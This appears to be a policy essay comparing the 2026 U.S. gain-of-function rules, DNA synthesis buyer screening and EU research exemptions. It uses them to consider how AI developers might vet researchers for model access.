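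The policy would therefore treat the same scientist's experiment differently depending on who funded it and where it was done. It would prohibit the experiment under an NIH grant, require it to be reported if a foundation funded it at the same university, and require nothing if it were done at an investor-backed start-up. Other laws would still apply, including the federal rules on possessing especially dangerous pathogens.

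The U.S. government acknowledges this gap in a footnote, saying that stopping all such research by American entities would take legislation. An interagency working group is to explore options for privately funded research. Until Congress acts, the policy is in effect a condition on grants. It may cover much of academic biology, but a determined company could avoid it entirely.

### When a computer design becomes covered

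The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use software "to design novel forms of biological agents". It applies once researchers propose to create or modify an agent based on that work, if doing so would meet either gain-of-function definition.

A university group could use a federal grant to train and improve an AI model that designs altered viruses, generate designs with it, and publish the results without triggering the prohibition. If the group then applied for money to make one of the viruses, the policy would apply to the proposal, before any lab work began. The group wouldn't have to succeed, because research that only "seeks" a listed outcome can qualify.

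Computational work loses this protection if it involves an entity of concern. The policy therefore restricts this work according to who takes part rather than how risky the project is. The government won't fund even a harmless modelling project in a country on its list, but it may fund a much riskier one in the United States.

There are good reasons to limit the policy to laboratory work. A design that exists only on a computer can't infect anyone and may not work, and a broad ban on biological software would also affect people who design vaccines and drugs. But the policy lists an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge, among the consequences that can make laboratory research dangerous. If one hazardous finding from a laboratory counts, a model that can generate many such findings arguably should too.

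The line also leaves a way around the rules. One group can publish a model with federal support, and a privately funded laboratory can make what the model designs, without either violating the prohibition. Stopping the laboratory would depend on other measures, such as checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose this over a ban on funding. Monitoring doesn't restrict any model now, though it might lead to stricter rules later.

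### Too permissive or too restrictive

Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Both are plausible under the same text, because a lenient reviewer could decide that hardly any experiment carries a substantial risk, and a nervous one could find that risk in most work on infectious disease.

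NIH's pause in 2025 is the best evidence of how a strict reading of the rules can affect research. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of those because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find genes behind drug resistance, persistence and immune evasion, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. In a letter, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, identified another 172 awards for possible suspension.

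The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overrode NIH experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe. NIH gave a different explanation, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said its leaders had asked staff to list every project that might meet the definition, but staff had "inappropriately" removed some based on their own judgment. Memoli then ordered a temporary pause on every project on the full list.

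Even by NIH's account, officials stopped work because it might fall within a broad category, although specialists had judged it safe. A short pause to sort out the cases would be defensible, but this pause was still in force more than a year later. The suspensions came under the executive order, so they don't show how reviewers will apply the 2026 policy, which offers such projects a route to approval. But the policy keeps the category on resistance to treatment almost word for word.

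Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious-disease research generally. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions are broad, the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalty is high (ASM, 2026). The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

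HHS, the federal health department, replies in its press release that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. It also defends moving away from a pathogen list, arguing that rules should follow the potential consequences of research. This is the government's strongest argument, since no list written before 2020 could have named the virus that causes Covid. Its claim to have made the rules clearer is less convincing. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the department's preparedness office, describes "a single, clear standard", but the standard's central distinction depends on an undefined phrase. The guidance could fix much of this by giving examples of experiments on each side of that distinction.

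### A project test for access to models

AI developers already use a version of the project test. OpenAI approved particular uses for its GPT-2 partners, including the Middlebury group that retrained the model on extremist texts. This resembled gain-of-function research because the group deliberately made a model better at something harmful to study the danger. A reviewer following the biology policy would ignore Middlebury's reputation and ask what the retrained model could do if it got out.

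The duty to stop and report would transfer easily to AI. Developers can't always predict what a model will be able to do, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. A researcher who unexpectedly produced a dangerous ability could be required to stop and tell the developer within 24 hours. Random audits would transfer too. A developer could sample the projects that applicants had described as harmless and compare the descriptions with the logs. A review body that served several developers would reduce the conflict of interest when a company judges access to its own product. It would also prevent an applicant whom one company had refused from simply trying the next.

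Approving a project is less useful when researchers are given access to a general-purpose model. A grant pays for a particular experiment, which needs particular materials and usually involves colleagues who would notice a change of plan. But a researcher approved to test a model's knowledge of vaccines can use the same login to ask about anything else a minute later, and only whoever hosts the model could notice, by checking the logs.

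Review would also have to be much faster. Z.ai's trusted partners got GLM-5.3 two weeks before its public release, so even a 30-day expedited review would have finished too late for early access. Developers could approve projects in advance and let researchers continue them on each new model. However, a project that is safe on a weak model may be dangerous on a stronger one, and the biology policy requires researchers to stop and report when a change in context raises the risk.

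The two systems also have different leverage. Losing federal grants for five years could be disastrous for a university laboratory but wouldn't worry an AI company funded by investors. A developer that hosts its model can cut off any outside user, including the privately funded researchers whom the biology policy mostly doesn't cover. But the developer's own staff can run the same experiments on the same model without a federal grant or an outside host's permission.

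## Screening the buyers of synthetic DNA

The gain-of-function policy does little to stop a privately funded laboratory from making a virus that someone else's AI model designed, but the laboratory would usually have to buy the DNA first. Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers submit online, and biologists routinely buy it for vaccines, diagnostic tests and ordinary experiments. A few of those sequences come from dangerous pathogens, so suppliers have had to work out how to tell whether a customer is a genuine researcher. Some have screened orders for nearly two decades, and theirs is probably the most developed practice of this kind.

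### From a criminal law to a customer check

*Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), Section 175 of Title 18 in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Even without a weapon, a person can be sentenced to up to ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity not "reasonably justified by a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose".

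The original *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) protected peaceful purposes in general and didn't mention research. Congress added the lesser offence and the words "bona fide research" in 2001, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2011). Congress left out a comma in one place, so the law protected "protective bona fide research", which a prosecutor could have read as excluding research that wasn't defensive. Congress inserted the comma the next year.

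The section doesn't define bona fide research. A court can judge this afterwards from what the accused had and was doing with it, but a supplier has to decide before shipping, with little more than an order form. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) offers suppliers voluntary advice on making that decision. It says that people without a "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose" shouldn't get genetic material that could contribute to disease or toxicity.

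The guidance defines verifying legitimacy as authenticating the recipient as "a legitimate member of the scientific community". This is a test of standing, whereas the statute tests purpose. Standing is much easier to check, but a microbiologist planning an attack is a member of the scientific community, while an honest amateur may not be.

### What suppliers check

Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but they need to check a customer's legitimacy only if the order includes a "sequence of concern" or a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Most customers therefore never have to prove that they're researchers. A sequence of concern is one whose closest match is to a pathogen or toxin on the Commerce Control List or on the government's list of especially dangerous "select agents". A sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism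 doesn't count. HHS recommended that suppliers extend the definition, as soon as practical, to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) lists 12 kinds of evidence for those who do. Three may be enough by themselves:

- documents showing that the customer's institution reviewed and approved the project
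- proof that the recipient is registered to work with select agents
- for foreign orders, a Commerce Department form from the purchaser and final recipient

Suppliers can combine other kinds of evidence, such as an affiliation with the name of the institution's biosafety officer, or a publication history with a research plan. They can also ask for grant numbers, business licences or the proposed use of the order. They should not ask for more personal information than they need to establish who the customer is.

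A supplier could read these criteria as permission to accept the customer's own word, because the guide asks for "one or more" of the 12 items and the proposed use is one of them. Internal approval is good evidence when it comes from a university committee, but much weaker when it comes from an institution of three people who all want the DNA.

Most of the warning signs would be familiar to a bank, such as an identity the supplier can't confirm, a request to mislabel the package, payment in cash or by personal credit card, unusual secrecy about the destination, and delivery to a home. Others concern whether the order suits the customer, such as a proposed use that doesn't match the person's job. In one scenario in the guide, someone orders a synthesiser to a residential address that turns out to house a remodelling business, then becomes evasive about the research. If follow-up questions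 don't resolve the concern, the supplier should refuse the order and contact the FBI.

After delivery, responsibility passes to whoever holds the DNA. A scientist who gives a sequence of concern to a colleague should verify that the colleague has a legitimate use for it, record the transfer and keep the record for at least three years. In the guide's example, a professor offers a sample to a well-known researcher, who replies with a home address. The professor asks why, learns that the researcher is changing jobs, confirms this on the new university's website and sends the sample to the laboratory there. Nobody has to tell the original supplier. Each recipient is supposed to check the next, but if one fails to do so, nobody else may notice.

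### Three buyers

Suppose a university group orders several fragments that encode part of an Ebola virus protein, a case almost identical to one in the guide. The supplier holds the order until the group sends evidence such as the university's approval of the experiments, a grant number or a list of publications. A well-run group has all of these on file and can send them with the order, so the check takes little effort.

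An unaffiliated individual has a harder time passing screening but can do so. In the guide's example, an amateur biologist orders hundreds of very short pieces of DNA to her home. The supplier notices that some of them could together form part of plum pox virus, a plant pathogen. She says she didn't know this and needs the pieces for an experiment in storing data in DNA. The supplier offers to send everything except the suspicious pieces. She then provides a research plan, several peer-reviewed articles about her work and a newspaper clipping about her part in a synthetic biology competition, and the supplier fills the whole order.

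This is a generous outcome for someone with no institution, but she is unusually well documented for an amateur. A beginner with the same harmless project but no articles would probably get the partial order.

The guide has no example of a start-up without publications, which may be the hardest of the three cases. A company of four people might be developing a diagnostic test for Ebola from a rented desk in a shared office. Test development is on the list of legitimate uses, and the company can show a business licence and a research plan. But it may have no biosafety officer or grant, and it has a commercial reason to keep its work secret. It may also pay by personal card and be too new to appear in a trade directory. A cautious supplier could count four warning signs, all normal for a young company.

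The guide's list isn't closed, so a supplier could reasonably ask this company for the lease on its laboratory, or for a reference from an investor or a former supervisor. But a fake company can also register for a licence and write a plan. A patient impostor could produce most of the evidence available to an honest start-up, whereas getting a university's approval would require other people to be fooled or complicit.

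### Testing the suppliers

Screening only helps if suppliers carry it out. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, recounts that a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006. In the best-known test since then, Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined screening practices as of October 2023. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a Senate committee that the team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them.

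Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that they ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit that has no laboratory. A customer check should have rejected this buyer. They also limited how far they disguised the orders, so that screening in line with government guidance should have caught them. Of the 36 suppliers that shipped, one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked after noticing fragments of the gene for ricin, a poison, which the team had also ordered from some suppliers. It then sent the influenza fragments without comment.

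The team later ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight American suppliers outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members screen orders voluntarily. By then, law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers about the first test. All eight shipped the fragments, and none verified the buyer's identity or reported the order.

This is strong evidence that voluntary checks weren't restricting access, but weaker evidence about why. The design couldn't distinguish a supplier that missed the sequence from one that detected it and chose not to ask. Several consortium members said afterwards that they had detected the sequences and shipped anyway, because each fragment was legal and harmless alone. They said they couldn't demand authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors, and couldn't see what a buyer had ordered elsewhere.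 The team didn't test Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market. It measured suppliers against guidance from 2010, since the 2023 version had only just come out. Making a live virus from such fragments would take further skill.

The suppliers' explanation suggests that better criteria alone wouldn't have helped much. Even a supplier with a perfect list of acceptable evidence loses the sale if its competitor doesn't ask for any. There is some support for this from France, where suppliers had previously turned down free screening tools. Edison and colleagues report that more of these suppliers adopted screening tools after the French government publicised rules on certain DNA fragments in 2024.

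More recent evidence is limited. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a 2026 strategy paper from a Washington think tank, mentions that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office "with zero questions". This was a single order, but it is uncomfortably similar to the start-up example. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* described tests planned for 2024 and 2025 using customers with different attributes. These could show whether suppliers treat a start-up differently from a university, but no results appear to be public.

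### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, under Executive Order 14292, the order that also led to the new gain-of-function rules. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that already made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains the main changes.

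Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy any synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must run each order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers. HHS and the agriculture department will keep the public list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff.

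| | 2023 guidance | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Condition of federal life sciences funding |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years | 50 nucleotides |
| Who tests the screening | The supplier, possibly with outside partners | NIST |
| Customer checks | Identity always, legitimacy for sequences of concern | Customer verification required for certification |
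| Suspicious orders | Suppliers encouraged to tell the FBI | Screeners must report flagged orders, and suppliers must report unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

Benchtop synthesisers will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027, when it will replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance. Researchers and institutions that break the rules face much the same loss of funding as under the gain-of-function policy. Because the policy ties compliance to federal payments, violators may also face claims under the law against defrauding the government.

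For federally funded customers, this should fix much of the incentive problem that the MIT test exposed. A certified supplier that asks awkward questions can't lose grant-funded laboratories to uncertified suppliers, because those laboratories aren't allowed to buy from them.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought some key terms were still vague, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage. He remains concerned about sequences below the 50-nucleotide threshold and about buyers who split orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the requirements for benchtop machines cover only new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not obliged, to buy back the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work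 so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

The public list of certified suppliers may also help malicious buyers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Researchers need the list to follow the rules, but anyone can use it to work out which suppliers aren't certified. This matters less if nearly every supplier is certified.

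### Private buyers and the two bills

The policy would cover the university group if it has federal life sciences funding, even though this buyer's legitimacy is the easiest to establish. The amateur could buy from any supplier, and so could the start-up if only investors fund it.

According to NTI, the policy says agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but provides no means of enforcing this. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, perhaps because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do.

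Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. *The Homology Trap* (2026), a trend-spotting report from Shaping Tomorrow, puts the civil penalties at up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

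The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to combine them into one law covering all suppliers, resellers and manufacturers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. NTI hopes the combined bill will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

The industry is unusually willing to be regulated. Esvelt told the Senate that the consortium had asked Congress to regulate it, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Companies that already pay for screening have a reason to support a law, since it would impose the same cost on their competitors. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that a law could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers may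 adopt it to keep their American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers who vet researchers could start by agreeing on what counts as evidence. A shared guide with worked examples, like the one HHS wrote, would let applicants prepare their documents once and would make arbitrary refusals easier to spot. The examples should cover start-ups without publications, since a lot of AI safety and security work happens in small new organisations.

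The MIT team's outside testing found failures that no supplier had reported about itself, and the method would be easy to adapt to AI developers. Testers could apply for access to less restricted models using invented people and institutions, with the knowledge of the authorities, and publish how many developers approved them. A good test would also include genuine researchers with little documentation, because a developer can reject every impostor by rejecting everyone.

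Developers could also report applicants whose claims fail verification, as DNA suppliers must under the new policy, so that impostors can't just try another company. But the threshold for reporting should be high. An independent researcher shouldn't be reported to the FBI for being unable to name a biosafety officer, or the AI equivalent.

Esvelt complained in 2024 that nobody tells DNA suppliers "which researchers and projects are legitimate". Edison and colleagues propose that the government let researchers register online for particular DNA fragments, giving either a research goal or their institution's approval. A supplier's software could then verify the registration instantly. With a similar credential for AI, developers would not each have to investigate the same people, and small companies would not have to interpret a biologist's or hacker's CV.

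The credential would have to cover much more than it does for DNA, though, because a model developer mostly has to approve a person rather than a specific item. A DNA order is a fixed sequence, so the supplier can check all of it against a list of dangerous sequences before shipping, and can hold the order for a week while asking questions. A model login allows open-ended use, and there is no equivalent list of dangerous requests. Developers can screen each request automatically, but users expect an answer in seconds, and a harmful project can consist of many questions that each look unremarkable.

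Item-by-item inspection faces some difficulty even for DNA, because it relies on resemblance to known threats. HHS recognised in 2023 that someone might design harmful proteins with entirely new sequences, and Shaping Tomorrow argues that AI has made resemblance a poor basis for screening. Edison and colleagues are less worried about viruses for now, since working viruses designed with AI have closely resembled natural ones. NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which would provide better evidence than either argument.

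Hosted models have one advantage over DNA, which is that the host can read the logs and close the account. A DNA supplier cannot monitor its product after delivery and has to trust each recipient to vet the next. Downloadable weights are closer to a benchtop synthesiser, which makes whatever DNA its owner asks for. The 2026 policy requires outside permission for each job on a new synthesiser. A developer could build the same requirement into the software it distributes with its weights, but anyone running the weights on their own computer could use different software.

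## European research exemptions and vetted researchers

A DNA supplier decides whether a customer is a genuine researcher, with help from official guidance. In the European Union, three laws that affect AI each set their own test for what counts as research. The laws were written for different purposes, so the same project can qualify under one but not another.

| Law | What researchers gain | What matters | Who decides |
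|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | Freedom from the Act's requirements | What the model is for, and whether it has reached the market | The developer, though a regulator may later disagree |
| Digital Services Act (2022) | Data held by large platforms and search engines | Institution, independence, funding, security and project | A national regulator |
| Copyright Directive (2019) | Permission to copy works for data mining | Institution, and who controls it | The institution, though a copyright owner may sue |

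### Two exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 2(6), none of this applies to models or systems "developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (2024 wording, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

The word "sole" limits the exclusion to AI developed only for research, such as a model that a university builds just to study how neural networks handle grammar. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* reproduces the official explanation of the exclusion, under which any other AI system used for research stays subject to the Act. A commercial chatbot is therefore subject to the Act even if a chemist uses it only for research, because the exclusion depends on why the developer made the model, not on the user's profession.

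The exclusion is broad in other ways. It doesn't require a university post, non-profit status or openness. A company could keep a research-only model secret and still rely on Article 2(6), whereas US export law exempts research that its authors intend to publish. The Act doesn't define scientific research, and developers don't need advance approval to claim the exclusion. It applies regardless of a model's abilities, so it covers even a research-only model that could help design a pathogen.

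Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Commercially motivated work qualifies, because the recital expressly includes "product-oriented research". A company can develop a medical product under Article 2(8) for years, but the exemption ends at launch. By contrast, a model that meets the sole-purpose test can stay exempt for as long as it is in use.

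The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a university that builds software to rank job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, can train it on old applications without following the Act's rules. To test the software on people applying for real jobs, the university would normally need the national authority's approval of a test plan and the applicants' informed consent, and it would have to be able to reverse the software's decisions.

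Releasing a research model can change its status under the Act. According to the definitions in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, "placing on the market" means making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, and a provider can do this "for payment or free of charge", so even a free download can bring a model under the Act. However, only supply in the course of a commercial activity counts, so an academic who posts weights without any commercial purpose has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. If a company then builds a product on those weights, the product has to comply, whatever the status of the original research.

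A developer can also put a system into service by using it itself. Running an unreleased model in a company's everyday business therefore arguably brings the model under the Act, but a company that uses it only for experiments could claim the research exclusion. This is awkward for safety because a company's most capable model may be unreleased, and much of its internal use may be research.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Article 2*, an online copy of the amended provision, notes that the wording differs from the 2024 original. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards, high compliance costs and overlap with product-safety law, so legislators probably weren't trying to rewrite the research exclusions. But a laboratory that depends on those exclusions should check the current official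 text, not a 2024 copy.

The regulation also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, developers may still work on the underlying technical capabilities, because the ban applies to providers only when they market a system or put it into service. People who test whether a system complies may also generate abuse material if national law gives them a defence, so a test that is legal in one member state might be a crime in another.

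### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much stricter test, because it forces companies to hand over data they would rather keep. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant must meet seven conditions in Article 40(8), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces:

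- affiliation to a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of the research funding
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data
- a request for no more data, and for no longer, than the research needs
- a project that studies systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or the measures companies take against them
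- a commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

Vetted researcher status covers only the project in the application. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for internet research, points out that applicants can be based anywhere, so an American studying risks in the EU can apply. Campaign groups may also qualify, since research organisations under *DSA Recital 97* can include civil society bodies that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

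The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides each request. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but it only gives an initial opinion. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to approve the request or explain a refusal, and can extend this deadline if it gives reasons. Much of this work falls on Ireland. Its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

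If the regulator approves a project, it orders the company to provide the data and decides how. It can require a secure environment where each researcher has an individual login and the operator keeps logs. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The company can also ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part, and the regulator's decision stands if mediation fails.

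Under the DSA, a company can't deny a researcher access for criticizing it, whereas AI developers usually choose their own outside researchers. The regulator can end a researcher's access only if an investigation finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, and it must first give the researcher a chance to respond.

So far, though, hardly anyone has benefited. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said then that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In September, Katrin Weller of the German social-science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to notes by Bruns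 (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The application portal had been open for more than ten months by then. There is no official count of refusals, but at least one application has been refused.

That refusal, issued by the Irish regulator in February 2026, went to two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. They had applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that their team failed five of the seven conditions.

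One failure was on affiliation, although the applicants worked full time at their universities. They had sent documents that weren't in English or Irish, the only languages accepted by the deciding authority, Coimisiún na Meán, and they hadn't explained their commercial independence in enough detail. The delegated act suggests that a declaration could be enough to show independence, so the regulator may expect more than applicants would guess from the rules. The other three failures concerned security, the need for the data, and how the team would publish its results while protecting personal data.

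Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They had also applied before much of the official guidance existed. This is one team's account of one decision, and later applicants may do better. But two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot of this procedure, and they still couldn't prove that they worked at a university. A small research group without a legal department will probably struggle too.

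Article 40(12) provides an easier route to data that is already public. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need to belong to a research organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The company makes the first decision, so it has more opportunity to obstruct access. The Commission has opened several proceedings over access to public data and has fined X.

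These rules now apply directly to an AI developer, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the data-access duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. Telecompaper reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

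A vetted researcher could then request internal data on the search function, perhaps including the results of tests on new features, an example the delegated act lists. But the DSA gives access to data for studying a service's risks, so it is unlikely to give anyone the weights of the model behind ChatGPT, or a version that refuses fewer requests.

### Copyright and the LAION case

The Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners can't opt out, and a contract can't override the exception. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for data mining, but owners can opt out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Being a research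 organisation therefore helps most when an owner has validly opted out.

Under the Copyright Directive, a research organisation must have research, or education that includes research, as its main goal. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It loses this status if a company both has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results, so company funding alone doesn't disqualify a university. The DSA uses the same definition for its affiliation condition but adds a separate requirement of commercial independence.

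The leading AI case on these exceptions concerns LAION, a German non-profit association that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. To build it, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, and checked whether the picture matched its description. Kneschke sued over the copying done to build the dataset, not over training a model on it (IPWatchdog, *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception*, 2024).

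The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but the court found no proof that a company controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results. LAION had made the dataset freely available to everyone. The Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025. It accepted LAION as a non-commercial association whose purpose is AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. The case is now pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so this interpretation could still change.

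Stability AI supported LAION with computing power, and its Stable Diffusion model was trained on LAION's data. University researchers in Munich helped create the model, also using computing power from Stability AI. In 2022 the American writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering". He objected that a company can pay academics and non-profits to collect data or train models under research rules, then use the results commercially without taking responsibility for how they were made, paying the artists or giving them a say.

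The main reply is that LAION's exception covers only LAION's own copying. The dataset contains links and captions, not pictures, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures and needs its own legal basis for doing so. In the EU that would normally be Article 4, which requires the company to respect valid opt-outs. Publishing the dataset also helped people other than Stability AI, including academics who couldn't have collected billions of images themselves, and it allowed outside scrutiny. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset, and LAION withdrew it and later published a cleaned version.

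The appeal ruling weakens the idea that LAION's non-profit status was a loophole, at least in this case. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court held that the general exception also covered the copying, because the opt-out wasn't machine-readable. A company could therefore have copied the same picture legally. Non-profit status will matter more as owners learn to opt out in a machine-readable form.

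The reply to the laundering criticism is much weaker when researchers release a trained model instead of a list of links. A university can train a model on works whose owners have opted out, then publish the weights. A company can then sell access to the model without downloading the works. Whether this infringes copyright depends partly on whether the weights contain copies of the works, and courts have disagreed. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies, while the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The laundering criticism therefore seems to me too strong for LAION's dataset but fair for some models.

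### A professor, a sponsor and a start-up

Suppose a professor at a Dutch university trains a model to spot undisclosed advertising in TikTok videos. A marketing agency pays for the computing. The professor posts the weights publicly, and a start-up sells the model to advertisers as a monitoring service. The professor would probably meet the Copyright Directive's conditions but fail the DSA's. The professor could rely on the AI Act's exclusions with confidence only until the release.

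Under copyright law, the university is clearly a research organisation, and an agency that sponsors one project doesn't control it. The professor can therefore copy publicly available videos to train the model, even if their creators have opted out of data mining. A contract that gave the agency the results six months early might not change this, because the agency would have preferential access but no decisive influence over the university. An institute that the agency set up and controlled wouldn't qualify as a research organisation if the agency received its results first.

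The professor also wants data that TikTok doesn't publish, such as which videos users have reported as hidden advertising. The sponsor is a serious problem for this request. The professor can disclose the funding, but the delegated act also requires a declaration of independence from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project", and the sponsor, a marketing agency, has an interest in how well software can detect hidden advertising. Money from a company in an unrelated business might be acceptable.

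If the professor finds a neutral sponsor and gets the data, the DSA allows its use only for research on systemic risks, so training a model with the intention of selling it would break the rules. But vetted researchers also have to make their results public for free. If the model's weights count as a result, the professor may have to publish the same weights the start-up wants, unless this would expose users' personal data. The regulator could end the professor's access after learning that the professor has a stake in the start-up, but it couldn't recall the model.

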